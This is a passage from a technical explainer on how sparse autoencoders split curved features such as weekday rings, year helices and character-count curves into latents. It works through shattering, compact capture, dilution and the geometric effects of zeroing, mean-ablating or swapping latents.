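That last step looks too strong, at least for a circle. With optimal latent values, a point uses a single latent only if it lies very close to that latent's direction. For $\lambda/t = 0.1$ and closely spaced directions, about 90% of points would use two neighboring latents, regardless of the number of directions. The L1 penalty still favors more directions, each active on a short arc, but the count of 32 doesn't describe the outcome because it assumes that only one latent is active at a time.

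Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized sparse decoder will represent a manifold with a small, fixed set of directions. This is compatible with Dalili and Mahdavi's result, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two start from different assumptions. Bhalla and colleagues assume that the dictionary already contains such a set and that no two of its directions overlap much. For a flat circle, their condition requires every pair of directions to be at least 70 degrees apart, which rules out tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi compare the losses of different dictionaries, including ones whose directions nearly coincide.

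### What the theorem leaves out

The instability theorem applies only to the L1 penalty. It lets latents be negative and assumes one feature at a fixed intensity, a small $\lambda$, and ideal latent values. A trained encoder computes each latent with a single matrix multiplication and a threshold, and it may miss the ideal values by more in one dictionary than in another.

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so this argument can't explain splitting in them. Yet they do split features. Dalili and Mahdavi placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space with some noise, and trained five types of SAE with 256 latents each. All five, including TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents with similar directions. (This is their motivation for an autoencoder whose basic unit is a subspace instead of a direction.)

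In a TopK SAE, the limit on active latents probably has a similar effect to the penalty. Only a few latents can be active at once, so using two for one feature leaves fewer for any other features present.

An experiment by Bhalla and colleagues fits this explanation. They mixed 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and different values of $k$. At the lowest values, the SAEs split each manifold among unrelated sets of latents. At around $k = 4$, a small set of latents came closest to spanning each manifold. At higher values, the manifolds were split in a different way, with many redundant latents active on each point. Raising $k$ therefore doesn't ensure a compact solution, because the TopK loss doesn't penalize an SAE for using every latent it is allowed.

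### Dividing a fixed number of latents among features

A real SAE has to represent a huge number of features with one dictionary, so each latent that it adds to the weekday circle is one fewer for something else. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem, adapting earlier work by Ari Brill on how neural networks improve with size. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of activations in which feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ the number of latents that represent it, and $L_i(n_i)$ the loss that remains when it is present. Training then amounts to minimizing

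$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent represents a feature as well as possible and a second adds nothing. The $N$ latents therefore represent the $N$ most common features.

Curved features complicate this because their loss may keep falling as they get more latents. The model assumes two power laws:

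$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n) \propto n^{-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly frequency falls when features are ranked from most to least common. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly extra latents reduce the loss on one feature. When $\beta$ is small, the loss falls slowly but keeps falling as many latents are added.

At the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the total loss equally wherever it went. This gives

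$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the latents spread out to rare features. The number of features found, meaning those with at least one latent, grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, $\gamma$ is above 1 and a fixed share of the latents goes to the most common features, however large the SAE becomes. The number of features found grows only as $N^{1/\gamma}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features, and in a very large SAE about a third of all latents go to the single most common feature.

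A single common manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most frequent feature a manifold and gave every other feature a single on-or-off direction, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta$ much smaller. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents were all on the manifold.

The model assumes that every latent belongs to one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. A second toy experiment by Engels and colleagues partly supports the first assumption. They trained an SAE with 64 latents on two circles in perpendicular planes, and almost every latent that ever activated lined up with one of the planes. But only one circle was present at a time, and features in real models overlap. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions to some extent.

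### When intensity varies

All the toy circles so far had a fixed radius. Real features also vary in intensity, and this changes the result considerably.

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on two kinds of artificial data. The first consisted of hollow spheres, where every point is at distance one from the center. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and $\beta$ was about 0.05 for spheres of dimension six to eight. In the second kind, the distance from the center varied between 0.5 and 2. The SAEs did not tile this data, and the loss leveled off at about $2d$ latents, where $d$ is the dimension of the space. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. They probably learned a plain basis with two latents for each axis, one for each sign, which would be four latents for a circle.

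The encoder is a likely reason. On a ring of fixed radius, a high threshold can restrict a latent to a short arc. Suppose a latent is active when the activation extends more than 0.9 along its direction. At intensity 1, it covers 26 degrees on either side. At intensity 2, it covers 63 degrees, and at intensity 0.5 it is never active. No fixed threshold above zero produces the same arc at every intensity. With a threshold of zero, each latent covers half the circle at all intensities. If the reconstruction is also exact, the sum of the latents' values is on average at least $4/\pi$ times the radius. Four latents are enough to reach this minimum, so adding a fifth can't lower the average sum.

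If this explanation is right, the result may not carry over to TopK SAEs, which Michaud and colleagues didn't test. A TopK encoder keeps the highest-scoring latents instead of applying fixed thresholds. Ignoring biases, doubling the activation doubles every score, so the same latents still score highest and could cover the same arcs at any intensity.

The data with varying intensity are more realistic, since the weekday reconstructions form a cone. Michaud and colleagues call this result arguably their most important observation and the strongest argument against the worry that manifolds take up most of an SAE's latents. But their artificial features point in every direction within their subspace, whereas the weekday cone contains only a narrow set of directions.

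### Which case real SAEs resemble

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents on this scale, because nobody knows the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They tried to estimate $\alpha$ from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, but the estimate is of little use for deciding the question. When they ranked the latents of two SAEs by how often they were active, the frequencies fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, so they suggest that $\alpha$ might be between 0.5 and 0.7. But in their own formula this exponent is $1+\alpha$, so the same data would make $\alpha$ negative, which the model doesn't allow. Tiling would also distort the frequencies, since it replaces one common feature with many rarer latents.

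If thousands of latents tiled one low-dimensional manifold, many decoder directions would be almost identical to their nearest neighbors. Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer had few pairs this similar. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had considerably more, though some of these may be duplicates.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The dimension and curvature of a layer's activations helped predict how quickly the reconstruction error fell as the number of latents grew, beyond what the layer's depth could explain. On 150 artificial manifolds, dimension determined how quickly the error fell, and curvature determined how much error remained in the largest SAEs.

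These results make it more plausible that curved shapes use up latents in real SAEs. But Zaher and colleagues measured the geometry of whole layers, not single features, and most layers had SAEs of only two sizes to compare. Their fits therefore can't show how many latents went to common manifolds instead of rare features. For individual manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found more latents than a basis would need, many of them partly redundant, but nothing close to the millions in the simulation.

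## How the latents divide up a curved feature

An SAE can reconstruct the same circle about equally well with very different groups of latents, where a group is all the latents that together represent one feature. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, which they call shattering, compact capture and dilution. The idealized weekday ring, with each day at a point $(h,\, r\cos\theta,\, r\sin\theta)$, can illustrate all three.

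### Shattering, compact capture and dilution

Shattering divides the ring into nearly separate tiles. An SAE might have seven latents, each with a decoder direction that points at one day of the week. A sentence about Wednesday then activates only the Wednesday latent, and changing the day to Thursday turns that latent off and the Thursday latent on.

Compact capture uses a small, fixed set of latents as a coordinate system. The ring lies in a three-dimensional subspace, so three latents are enough if their directions surround it. Suppose they point at the corners of a triangle drawn around the ring, at angles $\theta_j$ of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Their values are then

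$$z_j = \frac{c}{3}\big(1 + \cos(\theta - \theta_j)\big), \qquad c = \sqrt{h^2 + 4r^2}.$$

With Monday at angle zero, all three latents are active on all seven days, so no latent represents a day by itself. Their shares of the total are 26%, 65% and 9% on Wednesday, and 3%, 61% and 36% on Thursday.

In dilution, several latents are active on each day, neighboring days share many of them, and the group is much larger than the subspace requires. For example, fourteen latents could form seven pairs, each active on one day and the days just before and after it. Wednesday would activate six latents, four of which would also be active on Thursday.

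| Arrangement in the example | Latents in the group | Latents active on Wednesday | Days on which one latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattering | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Compact capture | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Dilution | 14 | 6 | 3 |

More formally, suppose a feature manifold lies in a subspace of $m$ dimensions. A set $S$ of $m$ latents captures it to precision $\epsilon$ if

$$\Big\|\,x - b - \sum_{j \in S} z_j(x)\, d_j\,\Big\| \le \epsilon$$

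for every point $x$ on the manifold, where $b$ is a constant offset. The set $S$ has to be the same for every point, which rules out both kinds of tiling.

The guarantee of compact capture that Bhalla and colleagues prove has three conditions. The directions in $S$ must span the subspace, the full SAE must reconstruct the manifold with a small error, and the dictionary must satisfy

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2m-1},$$

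where $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two decoder directions. This last condition gets stricter as the subspace grows: the minimum angle rises from 70 degrees for a flat circle to 78 in three dimensions and 85 in six.

The condition applies to every pair in the dictionary, so the guarantee fails if even two latents for some unrelated concept are near-duplicates. Large SAEs presumably all contain such pairs. The proof also uses a step-by-step search to compute the latents, whereas a real encoder must compute them in one pass. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a real SAE could fail them and still capture a feature compactly, though whether any do has to be measured.

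### How the number of active latents changes the arrangement

The 48 artificial manifolds in Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark came in eight shapes, with six variants of each. The shapes also included tori, Swiss rolls, flat disks and line segments. The researchers rescaled every manifold to the same average size, so that large ones wouldn't dominate the loss, and gave each a random orientation in the 128-dimensional space. Every test point was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise.

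The TopK SAEs had enough latents to capture all 48 manifolds compactly. The manifolds have 126 dimensions in total, an average of 2.6 each. Because latents can't be negative, covering each manifold takes one more latent than it has dimensions. That makes 174 latents in total, and the SAEs had 512.

To measure capture, Bhalla and colleagues chose latents for each manifold greedily. They started with the latent whose direction explained the most variance in the manifold's true contribution, removed what it explained, and repeated. Then they reconstructed the contribution from the chosen latents alone, using the values the SAE had given them. Under compact capture, this reconstruction should be nearly perfect once the number of chosen latents reaches the dimension of the subspace.

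In these terms, as $k$ rose from 3 to 25, the SAEs went from shattering to something close to capture at around $k = 4$, and then to dilution. The two extremes make sense because four 2.6-dimensional manifolds together need about ten coordinates. An SAE with $k = 3$ can't give each manifold even one active latent, while an SAE with $k = 25$ has more than twice as many active latents as it needs, so many can be redundant.

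The optimum at $k = 4$ is harder to explain, because it leaves only one active latent per manifold. It may partly result from the test, which allowed up to four latents for a circle. Four latents that each cover a quarter of a circle, with one active at a time, can explain 82% of its variance, so the test could have counted coarse tiling as close to capture. On a different measure, based on which latents tend to be active together, the groups were clearest between about $k = 8$ and $k = 16$, which is closer to the value expected from the number of coordinates.

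Dalili and Mahdavi found that a tight limit on active latents affects high-dimensional features first. They counted how many latents accounted for 90% of a TopK SAE's contribution to each artificial feature. When they lowered the number of active latents per input from 64 to 32, the count for 16-dimensional features rose from 32 to 647, while the count for four-dimensional features stayed near 8. Reconstruction got worse despite the extra latents.

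### Weekdays and years in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues repeated the restricted-reconstruction test on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct its input from nested subsets of its dictionary as well as from the whole. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, with limits of 64, 128 or 256 active latents. The main analysis covers only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

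For each concept, they collected activations on the last token of simple sentences. The sentences included 420 of the form "It's {time} on {day}", 199 that gave a year, and 150 that gave a temperature.

Averaged over the manifolds and SAE types, the restricted reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the dimension of the subspace. If the SAEs captured these features compactly, it would have leveled off after a few latents. The latents also overlapped too much for this to count as shattering, so Bhalla and colleagues classify the SAEs as diluted.

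An average over so many manifolds and SAEs could hide exceptions. The weekday sentences also vary in clock time, and Gupta and colleagues found that almost all of this variation lies outside the weekday plane, so some of the extra latents may represent the time. However, this is unlikely to explain the result for every concept.

The individual latents look much like tiles. In Llama, their tuning curves, which plot how active each latent is as some quantity varies, rise and fall smoothly over part of a manifold and overlap with their neighbors. The term comes from neuroscience, where tuning curves plot the activity of neurons such as the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each place cell is active in one part of a room, and the rat's position can be read from the whole population.

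A tile can consist of several separate stretches, as the years show. Most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit of the year, which are active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The year 1987 would activate one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. This is efficient, because ten digit latents and about twenty decade latents could distinguish all 199 years. It also fits the shape of the feature, which Bhalla and colleagues describe as a helix. If each turn of the helix is a decade, a digit latent covers the same side of every turn.

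For weekdays, they sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the circle and recorded which latent was most active at each. The latents divided the space into regions for different days, but the borders depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs separated the days by angle, whereas SAEs with an L1 penalty separated them with straight cuts. This roughly fits the argument in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) that every SAE design builds in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts. The exact border between "Wednesday" and "Thursday" therefore partly reflects the SAE's design. That matters less if the model has seven separate weekday states, because hardly any activations would fall near the borders.

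### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed study of a tiled feature is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, tracks the number of characters already in a line. A model needs this count to predict where a line will break in text with a fixed line width. The study used ordinary prose with its line breaks removed and put back at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

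One crosscoder, which is like an SAE but covers several layers at once, had 10 million latents. Ten of these had smooth tuning curves for the character count. For example, one was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. The ranges got wider as the count rose, much as people's sense of number gets less precise for larger numbers.

The ten latents cover 150 different counts because two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths locate the count within the overlap. For example, the 35–55 latent is at half its maximum on both sides of its peak, so the neighboring latents' activations are needed to determine which side the count is on.

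Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, which lay along a twisting curve in that six-dimensional subspace. The researchers reconstructed the activations from the ten latents alone and got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the decoder directions, like a smooth line approximated by a few short segments.

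A linear probe alone would not have revealed the curve, because a single direction was enough to predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A curve that bends through six dimensions can keep neighboring counts apart while the activations all stay about the same length. Along a single line, 150 distinguishable positions would have to be either very close together or spread over an enormous range of magnitudes.

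The arrangement is tiling, because no fixed set of latents is active at every count. But it uses far fewer latents than the arrangement Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. Latents that can't be negative need at least seven directions to reach every point of a six-dimensional space, and this arrangement uses only ten.

The count of ten depends on how Gurnee and colleagues chose the latents. They kept those with smooth activation curves that varied a lot with the character count. In an appendix, they describe three latents that all cover about 20 to 45 characters. One is active for every line width, another mainly on long lines, and the last mainly near the end of a line. Including more latents like these would make the group look more diluted.

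They also checked whether larger dictionaries divide the count more finely, as Michaud and colleagues saw with a circle. Dictionaries of different sizes learned very similar ranges, with the same gradual widening. They call the tiling "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it. This is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't always produce finer tiles, though it comes from one feature in one model. A circle has no starting point, so if the anchor explains the result, weekday and month tiles might be less stable.

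### Whether tiles are fragments or coordinates

Bhalla and colleagues think single latents are the wrong unit of interpretation because only the whole group has a geometric meaning. They consider dilution worse than shattering because its overlapping latents follow no clear organizing principle. Gurnee and colleagues see the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The ten latents give approximate local coordinates, and together they describe the character count completely, apart from reconstruction error.

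The two positions differ less than they seem to, because both groups of researchers found that the latents preserve the shape of the manifold and had trouble interpreting individual latents. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of latents that were vaguely related to line breaks, but couldn't distinguish them by looking at examples of the text that activated them. The differences became clear only when they measured the latents on text with known line widths.

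They also describe a drawback of working with latents, which they call a complexity tax. A description in terms of latents may be true but have far more parts than it needs. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model compares the character count with the line width, and a separate family of latents tiles each quantity. If each family had ten latents, there could be up to 100 pairwise interactions to explain. In geometric terms, the comparison is a single operation, in which an attention head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

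Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built autoencoders that switch whole blocks of directions on and off together, and counted the bits needed to describe an activation. Grouping latents into blocks reduces the bits needed to specify which ones are active. Specifying 60 active latents out of 30,000 takes about 620 bits, but if the same latents come in 10,000 blocks of three, specifying 20 active blocks takes about 205. Larger blocks also need more coordinates per active block, which adds bits. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions of activations in the image model DINOv3, and their descriptions were shorter than those from single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity reported.

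Fel and colleagues take the stronger position that the multiplicity of latents is an artifact of the SAE and not a property of the network. Their main example is the image model InceptionV1, in which SAE latents respond to curves of particular orientations. One block of their autoencoder was active for all orientations and reconstructed the entire manifold. On artificial mixtures of manifolds, their blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each manifold, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. (If the score for the SAE uses one latent per manifold, as their matching procedure implies, a low number is almost inevitable for anything with several dimensions.)

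In the InceptionV1 example, the network's own neurons also divide up the orientations, with each neuron active over a limited range. No SAE produced this division, so it is evidence against the view that the feature is a single unit. A method that can only find blocks will also tend to describe a manifold as a block. The results show that one block is a shorter description of the feature, but they don't establish that the network treats it as one unit.

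It is also possible that some tiles are the model's real features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* starts with twelve separate one-dimensional features whose correlations follow a cycle, like those of the months. A small autoencoder compressing them into fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle. With six to ten dimensions it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each its own perpendicular direction. A circle of months could therefore be a compressed set of twelve features, and a latent for March would then accurately represent one of them. The toy model assumes separate features, so it can only show that this is possible. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), treats the true dimension of circular features as an open question for this reason.

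### What a latent's label can tell a researcher

These views imply different things about a label such as "Wednesday". If the latent is a copy of a real one-dimensional feature, the label is complete, and other SAEs should find the same latent. If it is a local coordinate, the label should name a range, like "35 to 55 characters", and be useful only alongside the values of neighboring latents, though other SAEs should still find similar ranges. If the latent is a fragment, its label may be correct about when it is active but misleading about what the model represents, and another SAE could divide the feature differently.

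*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the Bhalla study, gives the labels of two latents from the temperature manifold in Llama: "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Goodfire accepts that labels like these may be accurate locally, but neither suggests that the two latents belong to one scale.

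The comparison between SAEs gives some support to both Bhalla and Gurnee. Bhalla and colleagues matched latents across different types of SAE and found that the decoder directions agreed only weakly, while the latents' responses to points on one manifold agreed strongly. A group of latents seems to provide fairly stable coordinates even though the individual latents are unstable. This instability is hard to reconcile with the idea that each latent copies a real feature, although different SAEs might also make different mistakes in copying the same features.

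Dalili and Mahdavi tested labels more directly in GPT-2, using an autoencoder whose units are groups of six directions. A language model wrote a description of each unit, then used it to predict which new passages would activate the unit. Ordinary latents scored 86 to 88% and the groups 83%, so single latents were slightly easier to label. The groups were better for identifying which member of a family, such as weekdays or colors, was present. A classifier identified the member 86% of the time from one group of six directions, compared with 69% from up to six latents chosen to detect the family in the best ordinary SAE.

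A latent's label can be accurate even when the latent accounts for only a small part of the feature. In an SAE for Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that responded to the names of months. The twelve most important, enough for one per month, contributed only 28% of the group's total activation on those names.

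## Where the activation goes when one latent is zeroed

Zeroing a latent moves the activation straight back along that latent's decoder direction. Where this leaves the weekday depends on how the SAE has divided up the ring, and an idealized example is enough to work it out exactly. Suppose the weekday feature contributes

$$u(a) = (\cos a,\; \sin a,\; 1)$$

to the activation, where the angle $a$ gives the day and the third coordinate is the intensity. Monday is at angle zero, and neighboring days are 51.4 degrees apart. The seven days then lie on a ring of radius 1 at height 1. Scaling the ring down gives the cone, where the radius always equals the height, with its tip at the origin.

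These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Real weekday loops are bent and noisy, and the tip of a real cone may not be at the origin. The example also leaves out the other features on the token, which the edit doesn't change if their directions are perpendicular to this one.

A tile that points at angle $b$ has the decoder direction

$$d_b = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(\cos b,\; \sin b,\; 1),$$

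which has length one. A value of $\sqrt{2}$ therefore produces a day at full intensity, and a tile with value $z$ contributes a share $w = z/\sqrt{2}$ of that intensity. The "day read" below is the day whose angle is nearest.

### One active tile

Take an SAE with seven tiles, one pointing at each day, and a sentence about Wednesday. Only the Wednesday tile is active, with the value $\sqrt{2}$, and it reconstructs the weekday perfectly. Zeroing it gives

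$$u - \sqrt{2}\,d = (0, 0, 0),$$

the tip of the cone, where no weekday is present.

The researcher wanted to remove only "Wednesday" but also removed "some weekday". The edit has two perpendicular parts. The first, $(\cos a, \sin a, 0)$, encodes which day it is, and the second, $(0, 0, 1)$, encodes that it is a weekday at all. Both have length 1, so each accounts for half of the edit's squared length. If the model can no longer work out which day comes two days later, either loss could be responsible.

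Shrinkage would make the removal incomplete. If it has lowered the latent's value by 10%, that 10% remains in the error term when the latent is zeroed, and the activation ends up a tenth of the way up the cone, still in the Wednesday direction.

Zeroing a latent with the same label can also give a different result. Suppose the SAE has one latent for "some weekday", pointing along the third axis, and seven more, one for each day, that carry only the horizontal part. Zeroing the Wednesday latent now leaves $(0, 0, 1)$, the center of the ring, which represents a weekday but no particular one. This would be closer to what the researcher intended. However, the latents' values on a Wednesday sum to 2 here and only 1.41 with a single tile, so the L1 penalty favors the single tile, at least for this feature on its own.

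### Two or three active tiles

If the activation instead lies midway between Wednesday and Thursday, those two of the seven tiles each contribute half the intensity. Weekdays may never produce such a point, since Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shift a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees. Such points are common for a continuous quantity like the character count, where Gurnee and colleagues found two latents active at most positions.

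It is easiest to measure angles from the midpoint, which puts Wednesday at −25.7 degrees and Thursday at +25.7. Zeroing the Wednesday tile gives

$$(1, 0, 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90,\, -0.43,\, 1) = (0.55,\; 0.22,\; 0.50).$$

The activation has moved 21.5 degrees towards Thursday. Its height is 0.5 and its radius is 0.59, slightly more than the cone's radius at that height. The extra radius comes from the error term, because the two tiles reconstruct only the midpoint of the straight line between the days, which is 10% closer to the axis than the ring is, and the error makes up the difference. If the edit discarded the error too, the activation would be exactly half of Thursday's.

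So zeroing "Wednesday" has turned an ambiguous day into a weak Thursday. The same can happen when the day is much less ambiguous. Suppose the activation leans only 6.3 degrees from Wednesday towards Thursday, and the two tiles divide the intensity in proportion to how close each is to the activation. Zeroing the Wednesday tile removes 88% of the intensity and leaves a faint day 43 degrees from Wednesday, which reads as Thursday.

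Tiles also don't have to line up with days. If all seven were shifted by half a step, an ordinary Wednesday would fall midway between two tiles. Zeroing one of those two would move the activation by the same 21.5 degrees, but it would still read as Wednesday, at half intensity, because the border with the next day is at 25.7 degrees.

A finer tiling makes each latent matter less. Suppose there are 28 tiles, 12.9 degrees apart, and three are equally active on Wednesday: one that points exactly at it and one on either side. Zeroing the middle tile gives

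$$(1, 0, 1) - \tfrac{1}{3}(1, 0, 1) = \left(\tfrac{2}{3},\; 0,\; \tfrac{2}{3}\right),$$

with angles now measured from Wednesday. The day hasn't changed at all, and two thirds of its intensity is left. This is the latent that a researcher would be most likely to label "Wednesday", because its direction matches the day perfectly. Zeroing one of the outer tiles instead shifts the activation by 6.3 degrees and also leaves two thirds of the intensity. To get close to the tip, the researcher would have to zero all three.

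These results follow from one formula. If a tile contributes a share $w$ of the intensity and points at an angle $\delta$ away from the activation's position on the ring, zeroing it leaves

$$\text{height} = 1 - w, \qquad \text{radius}^2 = (1-w)^2 + 2w(1 - \cos\delta).$$

On the cone, the radius and the height are equal, so the last term measures how far outside the cone the activation ends up. This term is zero when the tile points exactly at the day, and it stays small for narrow tiles because they are active only when $\delta$ is small. The intensity depends only on the tile's share. With six equally active tiles, zeroing one leaves 83% of the intensity.

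### Compact capture

In compact capture, a latent's zero need not mean that anything is absent. The simplest example is a flat circle of radius 1 with no intensity axis, represented by two latents that point along the axes and a decoder bias of $(-1, -1)$. This is the exact solution with two latents described earlier:

$$z_1 = 1 + \cos\theta, \qquad z_2 = 1 + \sin\theta.$$

At the top of the circle, $(0, 1)$, the latents have values 1 and 2. Zeroing the first moves the activation to $(-1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the center, well outside the circle.

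The first latent is naturally zero only at the leftmost point of the circle. Zeroing it gives every activation the horizontal coordinate of that point and leaves the vertical coordinate alone, so the whole circle collapses onto a vertical line. If the seven weekdays were on this circle, zeroing the latent would move the other days toward Thursday and Friday rather than remove one day. Tuesday and Wednesday would read as Thursday, Saturday and Sunday would read as Friday, and Monday would land exactly between Thursday and Friday, which would hardly move.

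*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that zero is an arbitrary value for a model's components and need not be neutral. In the two-latent circle, zero specifically means "far left", so it is not a neutral value.

A bias like this is unlikely for weekdays in a real SAE. The decoder bias is added on every token, and the vast majority of tokens have no weekday. On those tokens, both latents would need a value of 1 to cancel the bias, so they would be active almost all the time, which sparsity is supposed to prevent. The arrangement is more plausible for a feature that is nearly always present. For example, Gurnee and colleagues describe the character-count subspace as densely active, although the latents they found there were tiles.

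Compact capture can change the day without any help from a bias. Take the three latents whose directions surround the ring at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, which contribute 26%, 65% and 9% of the total on Wednesday. Zeroing the largest leaves

$$(0.43,\; -0.15,\; 0.35),$$

which is closest to Monday, at 35% of full intensity. Its radius is 0.46, about a third larger than the cone's at that height. Zeroing either of the other two leaves a point that still reads as Wednesday, though only just in the case of the 26% latent.

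An experimenter who checked only whether the model had stopped treating the day as Wednesday might count the first result as a successful removal, even though the feature would still be there with the wrong value.

### Means and swaps

The other baselines are easiest to compare on a Wednesday sentence in the SAE with seven tiles, only one of which is active. They give very different results depending on whether the researcher replaces only the Wednesday latent or all seven latents.

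Over a dataset with equally many sentences about each day, every tile has a mean of $\sqrt{2}/7$, or about 0.20. Setting all seven tiles to their means gives

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\sum_a u(a) = (0, 0, 1),$$

the center of the ring at full intensity. The day is gone, but the presence of a weekday remains because it is constant across this dataset, as Miller and colleagues would predict.

In general text, whether a weekday is present also varies. Suppose one token in 1,000 is a weekday and all seven are equally common. The same procedure then gives $(0, 0, 0.001)$, which is almost at the tip of the cone. Two researchers could therefore both report a mean ablation of the weekday latents but place the activation at opposite ends of the intensity axis, depending on the text they averaged over.

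Setting only the Wednesday latent to its mean across the seven weekdays leaves the other six latents at zero, so the result still represents Wednesday, but at one seventh of the original intensity.

To swap in Friday, the researcher copies all seven values from a Friday sentence. The Wednesday tile goes to zero, the Friday tile goes to $\sqrt{2}$, and the activation moves to Friday's point on the ring. McGrath and colleagues consider swaps probably the most principled kind of ablation, because each replacement is a naturally occurring set of activations. *Causal scrubbing*, a proposal for testing explanations of what a network does, also recommends swaps from randomly chosen inputs, because zero and mean ablation take the model off its usual distribution in an unprincipled way. The ring's center illustrates the problem with means, since it is the average of seven natural points but far from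 all of them.

This advantage largely disappears when the swap covers only one latent. Copying just the Wednesday tile's value from a Friday sentence into a Wednesday sentence is equivalent to zero ablation and moves the activation to the tip. Copying the Wednesday tile's value into a Friday sentence leaves the Friday tile active, so the activation becomes the sum of the two days' activations. This sum has a height of 2 and a radius of 1.25, and it points exactly at Thursday, a day that appears in neither sentence.

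The two values in that sum occur naturally, but not together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) illustrates the same problem with activations that vary together along two axes. Replacing one coordinate with the value from another natural activation can produce a pair that never occurs in the data.

Averaging activations also differs from averaging their effects, as McGrath and colleagues stress. For example, a later layer might contain a unit that detects Friday. It outputs how far the activation extends towards Friday within the plane of the circle, minus 0.5, or zero if this is negative. At the ring's center, which is the average of the seven days' activations, the unit outputs zero. If the researcher instead swaps in each of the seven days in turn, the unit outputs 0.5 for Friday, 0.12 for each of Friday's two neighbors, and zero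 for the other four days, an average of 0.11.

The table collects the main results, with the error term kept throughout. Full intensity is 1.

| Start and intervention | Day read | Intensity | Ring or cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, one active tile: zero it | None | 0 | Tip of the cone |
| Midway from Wednesday to Thursday, two active tiles: zero Wednesday's | Thursday | 0.5 | Just outside the cone |
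| Wednesday, three active tiles: zero the middle one | Wednesday | 0.67 | On the cone |
| Top of a flat circle, two latents with a bias: zero the first | 45 degrees further round | No intensity axis | Outside the circle |
| Wednesday, three latents around the ring: zero the largest | Monday | 0.35 | Outside the cone |
| Wednesday, seven tiles: set all to their weekday means | None | 1 | Neither; center of the ring |
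| Wednesday, seven tiles: set all to their means over general text | None | 0.001 | Almost at the tip |
| Wednesday, seven tiles: swap all from a Friday sentence | Friday | 1 | On the ring |
| Friday, seven tiles: swap only Wednesday's tile from a Wednesday sentence | Thursday | 2 | Neither; inside the cone |

### Whether these points are off the manifold

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that intervening on a single latent "pushes representations off the manifold" when latents correspond to patches of a curved shape, and that this is a reason steering a model through single latents often works badly. Steering usually means adding a latent's direction to the activation. The explanation fits the example well for that kind of intervention, because adding Wednesday's tile to the activation from a Friday sentence produces a point on neither the ring nor the cone.

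The explanation applies less clearly to zeroing. If "the manifold" means the ring, zeroing any tile in the table pushes the activation off it, but every token without a weekday is also off it. Bhalla and colleagues model each activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, with all other manifolds contributing nothing. The tip of the cone is this sum when the weekday feature is absent, so their model allows the result of zeroing the only active tile.

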